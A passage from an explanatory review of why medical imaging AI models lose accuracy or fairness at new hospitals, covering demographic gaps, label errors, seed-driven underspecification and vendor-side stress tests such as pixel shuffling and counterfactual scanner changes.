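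The rates fell to 20% and 21% when Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images so that racial groups had the same ages and disease frequencies. Much of the disparity therefore came from differences between the groups of patients tested, which a hospital can find in its own records but not in a vendor's data sheet. For fluid around the lungs, some of the disparity remained after resampling. Swapping one collection for the other was also a fairly easy test, since both come from large American hospitals and use the same labelling software.

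### Skin cancer detection on darker skin

The case for looking at representation is stronger in dermatology, because skin colour directly affects the image. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions that Stanford doctors had biopsied, so the diagnoses did not depend on visual judgement. Of these, 208 showed light skin, 207 showed dark skin and the rest showed intermediate tones. Patients in the light and dark groups were matched as far as possible on diagnosis, age, sex and date of the photograph. The table gives the AUCs of three algorithms for telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

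| Algorithm | Original test | All new images | Light skin | Dark skin | Common diseases only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.71 |

Three skin cancer classifiers, DeepDerm, ModelDerm and HAM 10000, all did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and DeepDerm did no better than chance on dark skin. At the thresholds used in the original tests, DeepDerm detected 69% of cancers on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%. Most of the patients in DeepDerm's and HAM 10000's training data were white, so a deployer could have predicted that these two would do worse on dark skin.

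But most of the fall from the original tests was unrelated to dark skin. DeepDerm's AUC fell by 0.27 between its original test and the light-skinned patients, and by another 0.11 between light and dark skin. One reason is that the new images included uncommon diseases. Another is that doctors biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so even the benign ones were hard to recognise as benign. HAM 10000 had also been trained only on images from a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument held to the skin, while the new images were ordinary clinical photographs.

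ModelDerm is a partial exception. Its training patients were white and Asian, and among common diseases its AUC was no lower on dark skin than on light. Fine-tuning the other two algorithms on the new collection removed the gap. DeepDerm's AUC was then 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark, and HAM 10000's was 0.74 and 0.77. These results do not show whether the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

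More recent evidence supports a moderate performance gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled studies and estimated that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that performance was best in specialist clinics and worst with smartphones. Rikhye and colleagues found no significant association between skin type and their model's errors, but their task was different, and a non-significant result does not rule out a gap. Even identically trained models can differ in how well they work on a particular skin type, so a vendor's list of the skin types in its training data is not enough to establish whether its product has a gap.

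### Whether equal performance carries over to a new hospital

A vendor may also report that its model works equally well for all the groups it lists. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, examined whether such a result still holds elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, varying the task, the training method and the patient characteristic across which they tried to make the model fair, and tested them on five other chest X-ray collections. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model misses.

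Models with a higher overall AUC in Boston generally also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. For each of 16 combinations of task and characteristic, the researchers correlated the models' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the other collections. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so the fairest models in Boston remained the fairest elsewhere. It was −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5.

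A fairness gap can also appear on new data when there was none on the training data. Yang and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert to identify X-rays with no finding. It wrongly cleared sick men and women at almost the same rate on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

The evidence is thinner for race than for age and sex, because only CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR record race. Even so, the results suggest that a vendor's overall AUC helps a deployer choose between similar models, but the vendor's figures on how equally a model performs across patient groups may not help at all. The hospital therefore has to measure the gap between groups on its own patients.

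### Reading race or sex from an image

Some disparities could arise because a model recognises a patient's race and uses it as a shortcut. Networks can recognise race from medical images, a task radiologists generally consider impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from external collections, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms.

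The researchers could not find an obvious explanation for how the networks recognised race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Networks could still recognise race from heavily degraded images, and usually from just one ninth of an X-ray. Heart ultrasound seems different. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), predictions of age and sex carried over to another institution, but predictions of race were less accurate and did not.

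A diagnostic model can contain information about race or sex without using it. A network turns an image into a set of numbers called features, and its last layer adds these up with different weights for each diagnosis. Suppose there are two features, *x* and *y*, and the pneumonia score is *x* + *y*. In men, *x* is one unit higher and *y* one unit lower than in women with the same lungs. The difference *x* − *y* is then two units higher in men, which reveals the patient's sex, but the pneumonia score is the same for both. Glocker and colleagues make a similar argument with coloured shapes. They conclude that a model can only use race if its features contain it, but finding race in the features does not prove that the model uses it.

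In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used features from six foundation models to tell Black patients from white ones in MIMIC-CXR, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.90. Four of the models had trained only on everyday images. They had never learned to diagnose X-rays, so race could not have entered their features as a shortcut to a diagnosis.

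The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the features to detect ten findings. They removed whatever part of the features predicted a given characteristic linearly, that is, through a weighted sum, retrained the classifier, and measured how much its AUC fell:

| Characteristic | AUC for reading it from the features | Average fall in AUC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
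| Race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to read but contributed almost nothing. The classifiers still performed unequally across racial groups, with an average gap of about 0.07 between the highest and lowest AUC, and removing race hardly changed that gap. Some of it is probably noise from the smaller groups. The method removes only linear information, and a more complex classifier could still read sex and race from what was left.

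Yang and colleagues' results give more reason for concern. Among their models, those whose features contained more information about a characteristic such as race tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 for the examples they report. Models chosen for having the least such information also had smaller gaps on other collections than models chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Kim and colleagues left the foundation models unchanged, but Yang and colleagues trained whole networks, which may have given their models more opportunity to learn a shortcut. These correlations still cannot show that a particular model uses race.

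The same caution applies to other medical foundation models. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) found that one such model's features differed more between the sexes and between racial groups than those of a network trained on CheXpert. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports consistent demographic bias in a foundation model across international datasets. It also reports that the model's features revealed age, sex and race better than radiologists could judge them, though this does not by itself explain the bias.

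A table of disease rates by patient group in the data used to adapt a foundation model may be more useful to a deployer than a description of the images the model was first trained on. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the characteristics that mattered most were nearly the same for all six models, regardless of their original training images. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the labelled data accounted for about half of the variation in how much the classifier depended on that characteristic. These results come from one hospital, and six models are too few to rule out small differences between them.

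### What a label means

Two data sheets can use the same word for different findings. Mount Sinai's software, for example, counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. Comparing four collections in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* required deciding which labels meant lung cancer. On a radiologist's advice, the paper used "lung lesion" in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and "mass" and "nodule" in the NIH collection. It left out "infiltration" as too vague.

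The same collection can yield different labels. The software that labelled CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports marks some findings as uncertain. Larrazabal and colleagues counted these as negative, while Kim and colleagues excluded them, along with findings that a report did not mention. Under the second rule, 97% of the images left for atelectasis were positive, presumably because radiologists seldom write that it is absent. A prevalence figure in a data sheet therefore means little without the labelling rule.

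Labels taken from reports can also be wrong. For the *Limitations* paper, two radiologists each checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, with 20 for each of six labels. They agreed with between 49% and 59% of the labels overall. Agreement was 75% to 85% for "no finding", but only 15% to 45% for pneumonia and 15% to 40% for lung cancer.

The labelling software seems to have caused most of the errors. Where at least one radiologist disagreed with a label, the original report supported the radiologist's reading in 61 of 71 MIMIC-CXR images and 64 of 70 CheXpert images. In one case, the software labelled an X-ray as pneumonia although the report said nothing suggested it. But the two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Because the sample had equal numbers of images for each label, the overall agreement does not give the error rate for the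 whole collection.

Such errors also affect the predictive value calculation. If only 40 of 100 images labelled as pneumonia actually show it, a perfect model will flag 40 of them, and its measured sensitivity will be 40%. A model that has learned to copy the labelling software's mistakes will score higher, so an internal test with labels from the same software may rank a less accurate model above a better one.

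Labels from doctors can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Daneshjou and colleagues asked three dermatologists to judge the study's photographs without the biopsy results. By majority vote, the dermatologists recognised 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% on dark skin. For common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. If a vendor's labels came from photographs alone, its model could learn to miss more cancers on dark skin even if the training data included equal numbers of light-skinned and dark-skinned patients.

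### Dividing a loss between images and labels

A model may do worse at a new hospital because the images differ or because the people labelling them work differently. Gordaliza and colleagues tried to separate these two causes in their December 2025 study of models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They estimated how performance would change if only the images differed, if only the annotation differed, and if both did.

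The two effects may not sum to the combined effect, so the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's effect over the possible orders of the changes. Suppose a model loses 7 points when only the annotation changes, 1 point when only the images change, and 10 points when both change. Annotation accounts for a loss of 7 points if it changes first and 10 − 1 = 9 if it changes second, so its share is 8. The images account for a loss of 1 point if they change first and 10 − 7 = 3 if they change second, so their share is 2.

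In practice, nobody has scans for every combination. Gordaliza and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to tell the old data from the new, and used the classifiers' output to give more weight to old examples that resembled the new ones in a single respect. As the design of each experiment would suggest, annotation mattered more after a switch of annotators, and the images mattered more at a new centre. This was true for both overlap with the human outline and F1. On F1, annotation accounted for 12.8% and the images for 5.8% after the switch, compared with 8.4% and 14.2% at the new centre.

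The change in overlap varied widely around the averages, from minimal for some pairs of annotators to 52.6% for others. A hospital would not be able to distinguish these cases if the data sheet mentioned only "expert annotation". It would need the written instructions the annotators followed, or sample outlines to compare with its own.

A new annotator changes only the outline that the model's is compared with, whereas a new scanner can change the model's outline itself. A low score after a change of annotator may therefore mean only that the vendor's experts drew lesion borders more generously than the hospital's did, and the hospital has to decide whose outlines it prefers.

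The method considers only images and annotation, so it could wrongly attribute an effect of different patients to one of those two factors. The researchers have not yet checked it on artificial data where the true causes are known. It also requires scans from the new hospital, so a deployer could use it to investigate a loss in performance but not to predict one from a data sheet.

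## Why models trained on the same data can fail differently

Two models trained on the same data can fail in different places. A model's errors at a new hospital depend on the function it has learned, meaning the output it gives for every possible image. The training data supply the right answers only for the images they contain. Many functions usually fit those images about equally well, and these functions can differ on other images. So a deployer could not work out a model's error at the new hospital from facts about the data alone, even if the vendor's data sheet listed every scanner, patient group and labelling rule, with case counts for each.

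The same data and network design could yield many models that do about equally well on internal tests, and something arbitrary, often the random seed, determines which one the vendor gets. The seed is a number that can set a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

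### A lung shadow and a scanner tag

In an invented example, a lung shadow and a scanner tag each predict a disease 90% of the time at the training hospital, where the tag happens to appear on exactly the images that show the shadow. At a new hospital, the tag appears on exactly the images without the shadow.

| Patients | Disease | Shadow | Tag, training hospital | Tag, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
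| 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45 | No | No | No | Yes |

A model that relies on the shadow is right for 90 of the 100 patients at each hospital, while a model that relies on the tag is right for 90 at the training hospital and 10 at the new one. The two models have identical data sheets and give the same answer for every patient at the training hospital, so neither the data sheets nor a test on that hospital's patients, however large, can tell them apart.

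The failure is easier to predict if the data favour the shortcut. Suppose each sign still predicts the disease 90% of the time, but the two signs occur independently of each other among the sick and among the healthy. A model that counts how many signs are present has an internal AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for a model that uses only one, so training rewards using the tag. If the tag's meaning reverses at the new hospital, the counting model's AUC falls to 0.50.

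D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure because the shortcut improves internal performance, so well-trained models will tend to share it. A deployer could predict the failure from a table of tags by diagnosis. In the original example, the same table would show that a shortcut was available but not whether the model had used it.

More varied training data can make one model fit better than the other. If the vendor added data from a hospital where the tag had nothing to do with the disease, the tag model would fit worse than the shadow model. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) formalize this idea in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Of all the models that a given network design can represent, they measure the share that fit the training and validation data well yet make different predictions on external data. That share depends on the design as well as the data, so it can't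 be determined from even a perfect description of the data alone.

### Ten retinal models and an unfamiliar camera

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in a model built for real use. They trained ten copies to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. All ten learned from the same American and Indian images and differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. This comparison is cleaner than the one in Badgeley and colleagues' paper, whose hip fracture models differed in both data and method.

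The training data came from four types of camera. On a fifth type, the ten AUCs were more spread out than on the internal test. The fifth type supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the internal test, and a smaller test set would produce some extra spread. The researchers allowed for this and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.007, so sample size is unlikely to explain all of the extra spread.

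Two of the models also had almost the same calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth, which was new. A hospital with that camera might therefore need a new threshold for one model but not the other. Because the researchers plotted each model's AUC relative to the spread on the internal test, their result shows that the models diverged on the new camera, but not that any of them did badly there.

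The evidence is weaker for ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy within some skin types varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. On the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), only type IV showed variation that was hard to attribute to sampling noise (p = 0.03, 798 images). The p-values for types II, III and V were between 0.29 and 0.54. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by chance about 11% of the time, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

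How much a model relies on a shortcut can also vary with the seed. In the same study, researchers trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender matched the share of women in those jobs in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

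### Different answers for the same patient

Models with similar average scores can make very different predictions for the same patient. In *Individual predictions matter*, Zech, Forde and Littman (2019) trained a chest X-ray model 50 times, changing only the order of the training images. For a typical X-ray and finding, the highest of the 50 predicted probabilities was about 12 times the lowest. The AUC on a large test set did not fully reflect this variation. Averaging the predictions of ten models reduced the variation by nearly 70%.

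*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with five types of medical image and four network designs, training 50 models for each combination. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the 1,000 models from the best in their group, although accuracy within one group differed by up to 16 percentage points. Test sets that can't distinguish models that far apart are too small to identify the best one. The share of patients for whom at least one of the 50 models disagreed with the rest ranged from 1.2% to 50%, depending on the task and design. These were internal tests, with no change of hospital.

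*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes counting seed variation as a source of uncertainty in claims that one medical imaging model outperforms another. A deployer comparing two vendors' figures faces the same uncertainty, because each figure usually describes a single training run.

Networks can organise images differently and still hold much the same diagnostic information. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared which chest X-rays different networks treated as most similar to a given one. Two networks trained on diagnostic labels and differing only in seed shared 6% to 10% of these X-rays, compared with 41% to 80% for networks trained with other objectives. For one of those other objectives, changing the seed reduced the overlap more than training on different patients did, though all the patients came from one hospital. However, a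 linear conversion between two networks let a classifier built on one work on the other with 98.7% of its original AUC, so low overlap does not prove that two networks will fail differently.

### Two designs trained on the same X-rays

Vendors also choose a network design, and a description of the training data does not reveal how that choice affects performance on unfamiliar data. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two standard designs on the same 191,027 CheXpert images. They tested both on MIMIC-CXR for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and fluid around the lungs.

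| Finding | Design | Internal AUC | External AUC | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | ResNet-50 | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.078 |
| Pneumothorax | DenseNet-121 | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.125 |
| Fluid around the lungs | ResNet-50 | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.077 |
| Fluid around the lungs | DenseNet-121 | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.073 |

DenseNet detected pneumothorax better than ResNet at Stanford but worse in Boston. The researchers suggest that DenseNet used location as a shortcut, because they think many of Stanford's cases arose when staff inserted a catheter on the right side. On heat maps of the areas that most influenced each output, DenseNet concentrated on the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases it identified with high confidence and in its 8 confident false alarms. ResNet's heat maps were more spread out.

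The reversal is uncertain. The internal test had only 202 images, about seven with pneumothorax, and the 95% confidence intervals were 0.81 to 0.99 for ResNet and 0.87 to 0.99 for DenseNet. The external intervals overlapped too. The team also trained each design only once, so a different seed might have produced a different order. For fluid around the lungs, the two designs were almost equal in both places. The study is better evidence that both designs lose AUC in Boston than that one of them transfers better.

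### Whether a better internal score means a better external one

A deployer could largely ignore underspecification if a model's accuracy on new data from the training source (internal accuracy) reliably predicted its accuracy on data from elsewhere (external accuracy). The strongest evidence that it often does comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and sizes and compared the two accuracies for each.

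For several datasets, plotting models' external accuracy against their internal accuracy gave points almost exactly on a line. R² is the share of the variation in external accuracy that internal accuracy accounts for. It was 0.996 for models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and tested on a re-created version of it. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 0.536 among models trained from scratch.

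The relationship between internal and external accuracy is a straight line only on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With a slope of 0.7 on that scale, as in the researchers' simulation, internal accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% correspond to external accuracies of 72%, 82% and 88%. Every model loses a predictable amount of accuracy, and models with higher internal accuracy also have higher external accuracy.

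In the study's only comparison between hospitals, however, internal and external accuracy did not have a linear relationship. The comparison used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which a model has to detect tumours. Among models with 95% internal accuracy, external accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The spread remained when each design's results were averaged over ten training runs, so random seeds alone cannot explain it.

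Internal accuracy can track accuracy on unfamiliar data across very different models but still be of little use for comparing nearly equal ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on ImageNet 50 times, and the standard deviation of the models' internal accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points. Among these 50 models, internal accuracy had no detectable correlation with accuracy on artificially distorted images. A vendor that picks the run with the highest internal accuracy has therefore learned almost nothing about which run is the most robust.

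#### When a better internal score is a bad sign

A model's accuracy on unfamiliar data sometimes falls as its accuracy on data like its training set rises. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on Camelyon17 when they followed the same networks through further training, and also on four of five other datasets. Earlier studies could miss the pattern because they combined results from networks with different seeds and looked only at the end of training. The decline was clearest in models that the researchers had trained to use different features, so it may be less pronounced in ordinary products.

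When many training labels are wrong, models with higher internal accuracy can have lower external accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments in which the two rose together when few labels were wrong but moved in opposite directions when many were. Stopping training before the network had fitted the wrong labels restored the positive relationship. The experiments used coloured digits and satellite images, so it is unclear how far the results apply to chest X-ray collections with unreliable automatic labels.

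#### What an average over all patients can hide

A strong overall correlation between internal and external accuracy can hide a large group of images for which it does not hold. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,800 models trained on four chest X-ray collections to separate images with a finding from images without one. The correlation was 0.86 on 71,433 external images from MIMIC-CXR, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 of them.

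Both figures can be true because a large gain on the remaining 23% of images can outweigh a small loss on the subset. If a model with a better internal score gains 20 percentage points on those images and loses 3 on the other 77%, its overall accuracy rises by about 2 points.

The researchers found the subset by searching for images that made the correlation as low as possible, which could have produced a meaningless group. To guard against this, they measured the correlation on models not used in the search, including models with different designs. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. In an art and photography dataset, the search found only small subsets with a negative correlation, so the method does not find large ones in every dataset.

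The chest X-ray subset is difficult to describe, though. A group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs appeared in 68% of its images, compared with 61% of all the external images, a difference too small for a hospital to identify the affected patients.

Shortcuts seem to partly explain why such groups exist. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that a shortcut in the data makes the relationship between accuracy on two subgroups nonlinear. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for estimating external accuracy without labels also fail when subgroups differ by a strong shortcut.

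### A mathematical limit on external error

Learning theory offers a guarantee that holds for every model a design can represent. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

Here *h* is the model, and H is the set of all models the design can represent. D_S is the distribution of images at the source (the training hospitals), and D_T is the distribution of images at the target (the deployer's hospital).

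| Term | Meaning | What a deployer needs to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| ε_T(h) | The model's error rate at the deployer's hospital | Labelled images from that hospital |
| ε_S(h) | The model's error rate on new data from the training hospitals | The vendor's internal test report |
| d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) | The divergence: twice the largest change, between source and target, in how often two models in H disagree | Unlabelled images from both |
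| λ | The lowest total error, source plus target, that any single model in H can achieve | Labelled images from both |

A deployer can read only the internal error directly from a document, but the documents also contain hints about the other two terms. A scanner missing from the vendor's list suggests a larger divergence, and different labelling rules suggest a larger λ. For example, if two hospitals had the same kinds of images but would label 20% of them differently, λ would be at least 0.20, because no model can agree with both hospitals on those images.

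In the example of the shadow and the tag, both models have an internal error of 0.10. They never disagree at the training hospital and always disagree at the new one, so half the divergence is 1. The shadow model has the lowest total error, 0.10 at each hospital, so λ is 0.20. The limit is therefore 0.10 + 1 + 0.20 = 1.30, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The limit is also the same for both models, although one has an error of 0.10 at the new hospital and the other 0.90.

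Half the divergence can also be close to 1 for real hospitals. Zech and colleagues' network could tell Mount Sinai's X-rays from the NIH's almost perfectly, so it would disagree with a model that always gives the same answer on nearly every image from one hospital and almost none from the other. Estimating the divergence from a limited number of images adds another term, which becomes very large for networks with millions of weights.

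The theorem is still useful for showing which information is missing. But Miller and colleagues point out that it cannot explain the lines they found. It can guarantee a predictable external accuracy only when that accuracy is close to the internal one, and in their experiments external accuracy was often much lower but still predictable. Prediction can therefore be possible in practice even when the theorem's guarantee is useless.

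### How much seeds matter compared with the fall itself

Underspecification limits what a deployer can predict about one model, but the deployer may still be able to predict how models trained on the same data with the same method behave on average. That average is less useful the more individual models differ from it.

The table shows results from D'Amour and colleagues' photograph experiments. Each entry gives the average fall in accuracy from the ordinary ImageNet test to a harder one, with the standard deviation between seeds on the harder test in brackets, all in percentage points. BiT is a larger network that was first trained on a much bigger collection of images. ObjectNet shows familiar objects in unusual settings. It covers only some of ImageNet's categories, so the falls listed for it are approximate.

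| Harder test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelated images | 56.2 (2.4) | 30.7 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 66.8 (0.8) | 40.0 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 65.9 (0.7) | 34.7 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 15.2 (0.3) | 13.9 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 50.0 (0.2) | 34.2 (0.5) |

Changing the images increased the standard deviation between seeds by up to 24 times, from 0.1 on the ordinary test. But each fall in accuracy was more than 20 times as large as the corresponding standard deviation. Anyone who knew the average fall could have predicted a new copy's accuracy to within a few points.

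These were severe distortions, and performance usually falls less between hospitals. In Yu and colleagues' review, about half of the algorithms lost at least 0.05 on external data. In Lockfisch and colleagues' comparison of two network sizes, the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds on internal tests ranged from 0.1 percentage points for blood cells to 3.7 for breast ultrasound. A typical external fall would be easy to distinguish from this variation for blood cells but not for breast ultrasound, and the retinal experiment suggests that the variation can grow on unfamiliar equipment. For pneumothorax, the two designs that Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained differed by 0.026 on the external test, well below the falls of 0.078 and 0.125.

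On Camelyon17, the average would be a poor guide to any one model, because models with the same internal accuracy lost anywhere from almost nothing to 45 percentage points.

If products trained on one make of scanner lose an average of 10 points on another, with a standard deviation of 2 between models, a deployer can expect a particular product to lose roughly 6 to 14 points. With a standard deviation of 8, the expected range runs from a gain of 6 points to a loss of 26. A vendor could report this spread by training its model several times and testing every copy on the same external data. Vendors rarely have a commercial reason to do this, but without the results a deployer cannot tell which range applies.

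The same uncertainty applies to each new version of a product. A vendor that retrains its model on the same data can reuse the data sheet word for word, but an external test of the old version is only indirect evidence about the new one.

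## Tests that add what the documents leave out

Testing a model can reveal what no description of its training data contains, such as which shortcuts it learned. Which tests are possible depends on who has the data. The vendor has the training images and can retrain models on altered copies of them. The hospital has plenty of recent images but often doesn't know the diagnoses yet. The hospital's own images with confirmed diagnoses are the most informative, but they take the longest to collect.

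### Shuffling the pixels

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for a vendor to estimate a model's external AUC without external data. The vendor first trains and tests a model as usual to get the source AUC. It then trains a second network of the same design on the same images with their pixels randomly shuffled, using a new arrangement each time the network sees an image.

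A shuffled X-ray looks like static. It has as many pixels of each brightness as the original, but no ribs, heart or lungs. If brightness had nothing to do with the diagnosis, the second network would have an AUC of 0.5 on shuffled test images. The researchers treat anything above 0.5 as a shortcut that comes from how hospitals acquire their images, and they subtract it:

estimated external AUC = source AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

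They trained one model on MIMIC-CXR to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Its source AUC was 0.85 and its shuffled AUC was 0.63, so the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. The paper gives 0.73, presumably because it used unrounded figures. The model's AUC on CheXpert images was 0.73.

The table shows this result and five of the study's other ten, with the estimates as published.

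| Training data | External data | Source AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Discharge summaries, MIMIC-III | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
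| Heart recordings, PTB-XL | LUDB | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all 11 pairs, the estimate was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.17 for assuming that the source AUC would carry over. The estimate was closer than the source AUC in eight pairs. It was further off in the CheXpert row, because that model's AUC fell by only 0.02.

Adding NIH images to the MIMIC-CXR training data left the source AUC at 0.85 but raised the shuffled AUC to 0.68. The estimate therefore fell, and so did the observed AUC on CheXpert. A deployer comparing only source AUCs would have missed this difference between the two models. The site-by-diagnosis calculation can give a similar warning from case counts alone, but shuffling can also detect differences that nobody recorded, such as scanner settings within one hospital.

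#### When the estimate is wrong

The worst estimate was for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. The formula gave 0.90 − 0.88 + 0.5 = 0.52, close to chance, but the model scored 0.70 on the external recordings. With only 157 external patients, the 95% confidence interval is wide (0.62 to 0.79), but it still excludes the formula's estimate.

The network trained on shuffled ECGs also scored 0.60 on shuffled external ECGs, the highest such figure in the study, so the formula had subtracted some information that does carry over to other hospitals. Some of that information may be medical, because one of the two diagnoses was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that tends to produce larger voltages, and shuffling a recording does not change its voltages. But both collections were recorded on Schiller machines, so a quirk of the equipment could also have carried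 over.

The estimate can also be too high. Suppose two hospitals put equally bright markers in different corners of their X-rays. A normal network could use the marker's position as a shortcut, but shuffling would scramble that position, so the test would miss the shortcut. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest other alterations for these cases, such as masking out the lungs to see whether a network can still detect pneumonia.

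A more basic limitation is that the shuffled AUC comes from a second network, so it measures how useful a shortcut is in the data, not how much the vendor's model relies on it. In the previous section's example of the lung shadow and the scanner tag, both models would get the same estimate. The formula also penalises a model that ignores an available shortcut because the real sign, such as a metal hip on a CT scan, is easy to see. If that model had a source AUC of 0.99 and the shuffled AUC was 0.80, the estimate would be 0.69, even if the model worked well elsewhere.

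A vendor could also make its product look good by training the second network badly, since this lowers the shuffled AUC and so raises the estimate. A deployer that relies on this test should ask for the code and settings, or ask that an independent party run the test.

### Changing the scanner in an image

A vendor may have many images from a certain machine but few confirmed diagnoses for them. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) use such images to train a generator that can redraw an X-ray as if it came from another scanner.

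The generator first uses an image and its scanner label to compute a set of numbers that describe the individual patient. The researchers then change the scanner label, keep the other numbers the same, and have the generator produce a new image. Ideally, the new image shows the same body as another scanner would have recorded it. The diagnosis also stays the same, so the researchers can compare a diagnostic model's performance on the original and altered images without collecting new diagnostic labels.

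To check the method, they trained pneumonia models on Spanish chest X-rays from one make of scanner or one sex, then tested them on altered images and on real images from the other group. They also trained breast density models on mammograms from one machine and tested them on three others. For comparison, they also tried simple changes such as brightening or blurring the images. The table shows the correlations between the predicted and real changes in performance.

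| What changed | Direction predicted correctly | Correlation, altered images | Correlation, best simple change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Patient's recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 | About 0.47 |
| Scanner and sex together | 100% | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Mammography scanner | 96% | 0.69 | Lower |

For chest X-ray scanners, the method even predicted that performance would rise when the scanner changed in one direction. For sex, it was harder to predict whether performance would rise or fall, because the real changes were smaller and varied more between models, so a small error could reverse the sign. Changing the recorded sex also changes anything correlated with it in the training images, which may include how staff took the image as well as anatomy.

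Although scanner effects were easier to predict in some respects, the method was worse at ranking them from the largest loss to the largest gain. The rank correlation was 0.49 for chest X-ray scanners and 0.70 for sex, which means the method put roughly 75% and 85% of pairs in the right order. A deployer should therefore trust the method more to predict whether a new scanner will improve or reduce performance than to predict which of two similar models will perform better on it.

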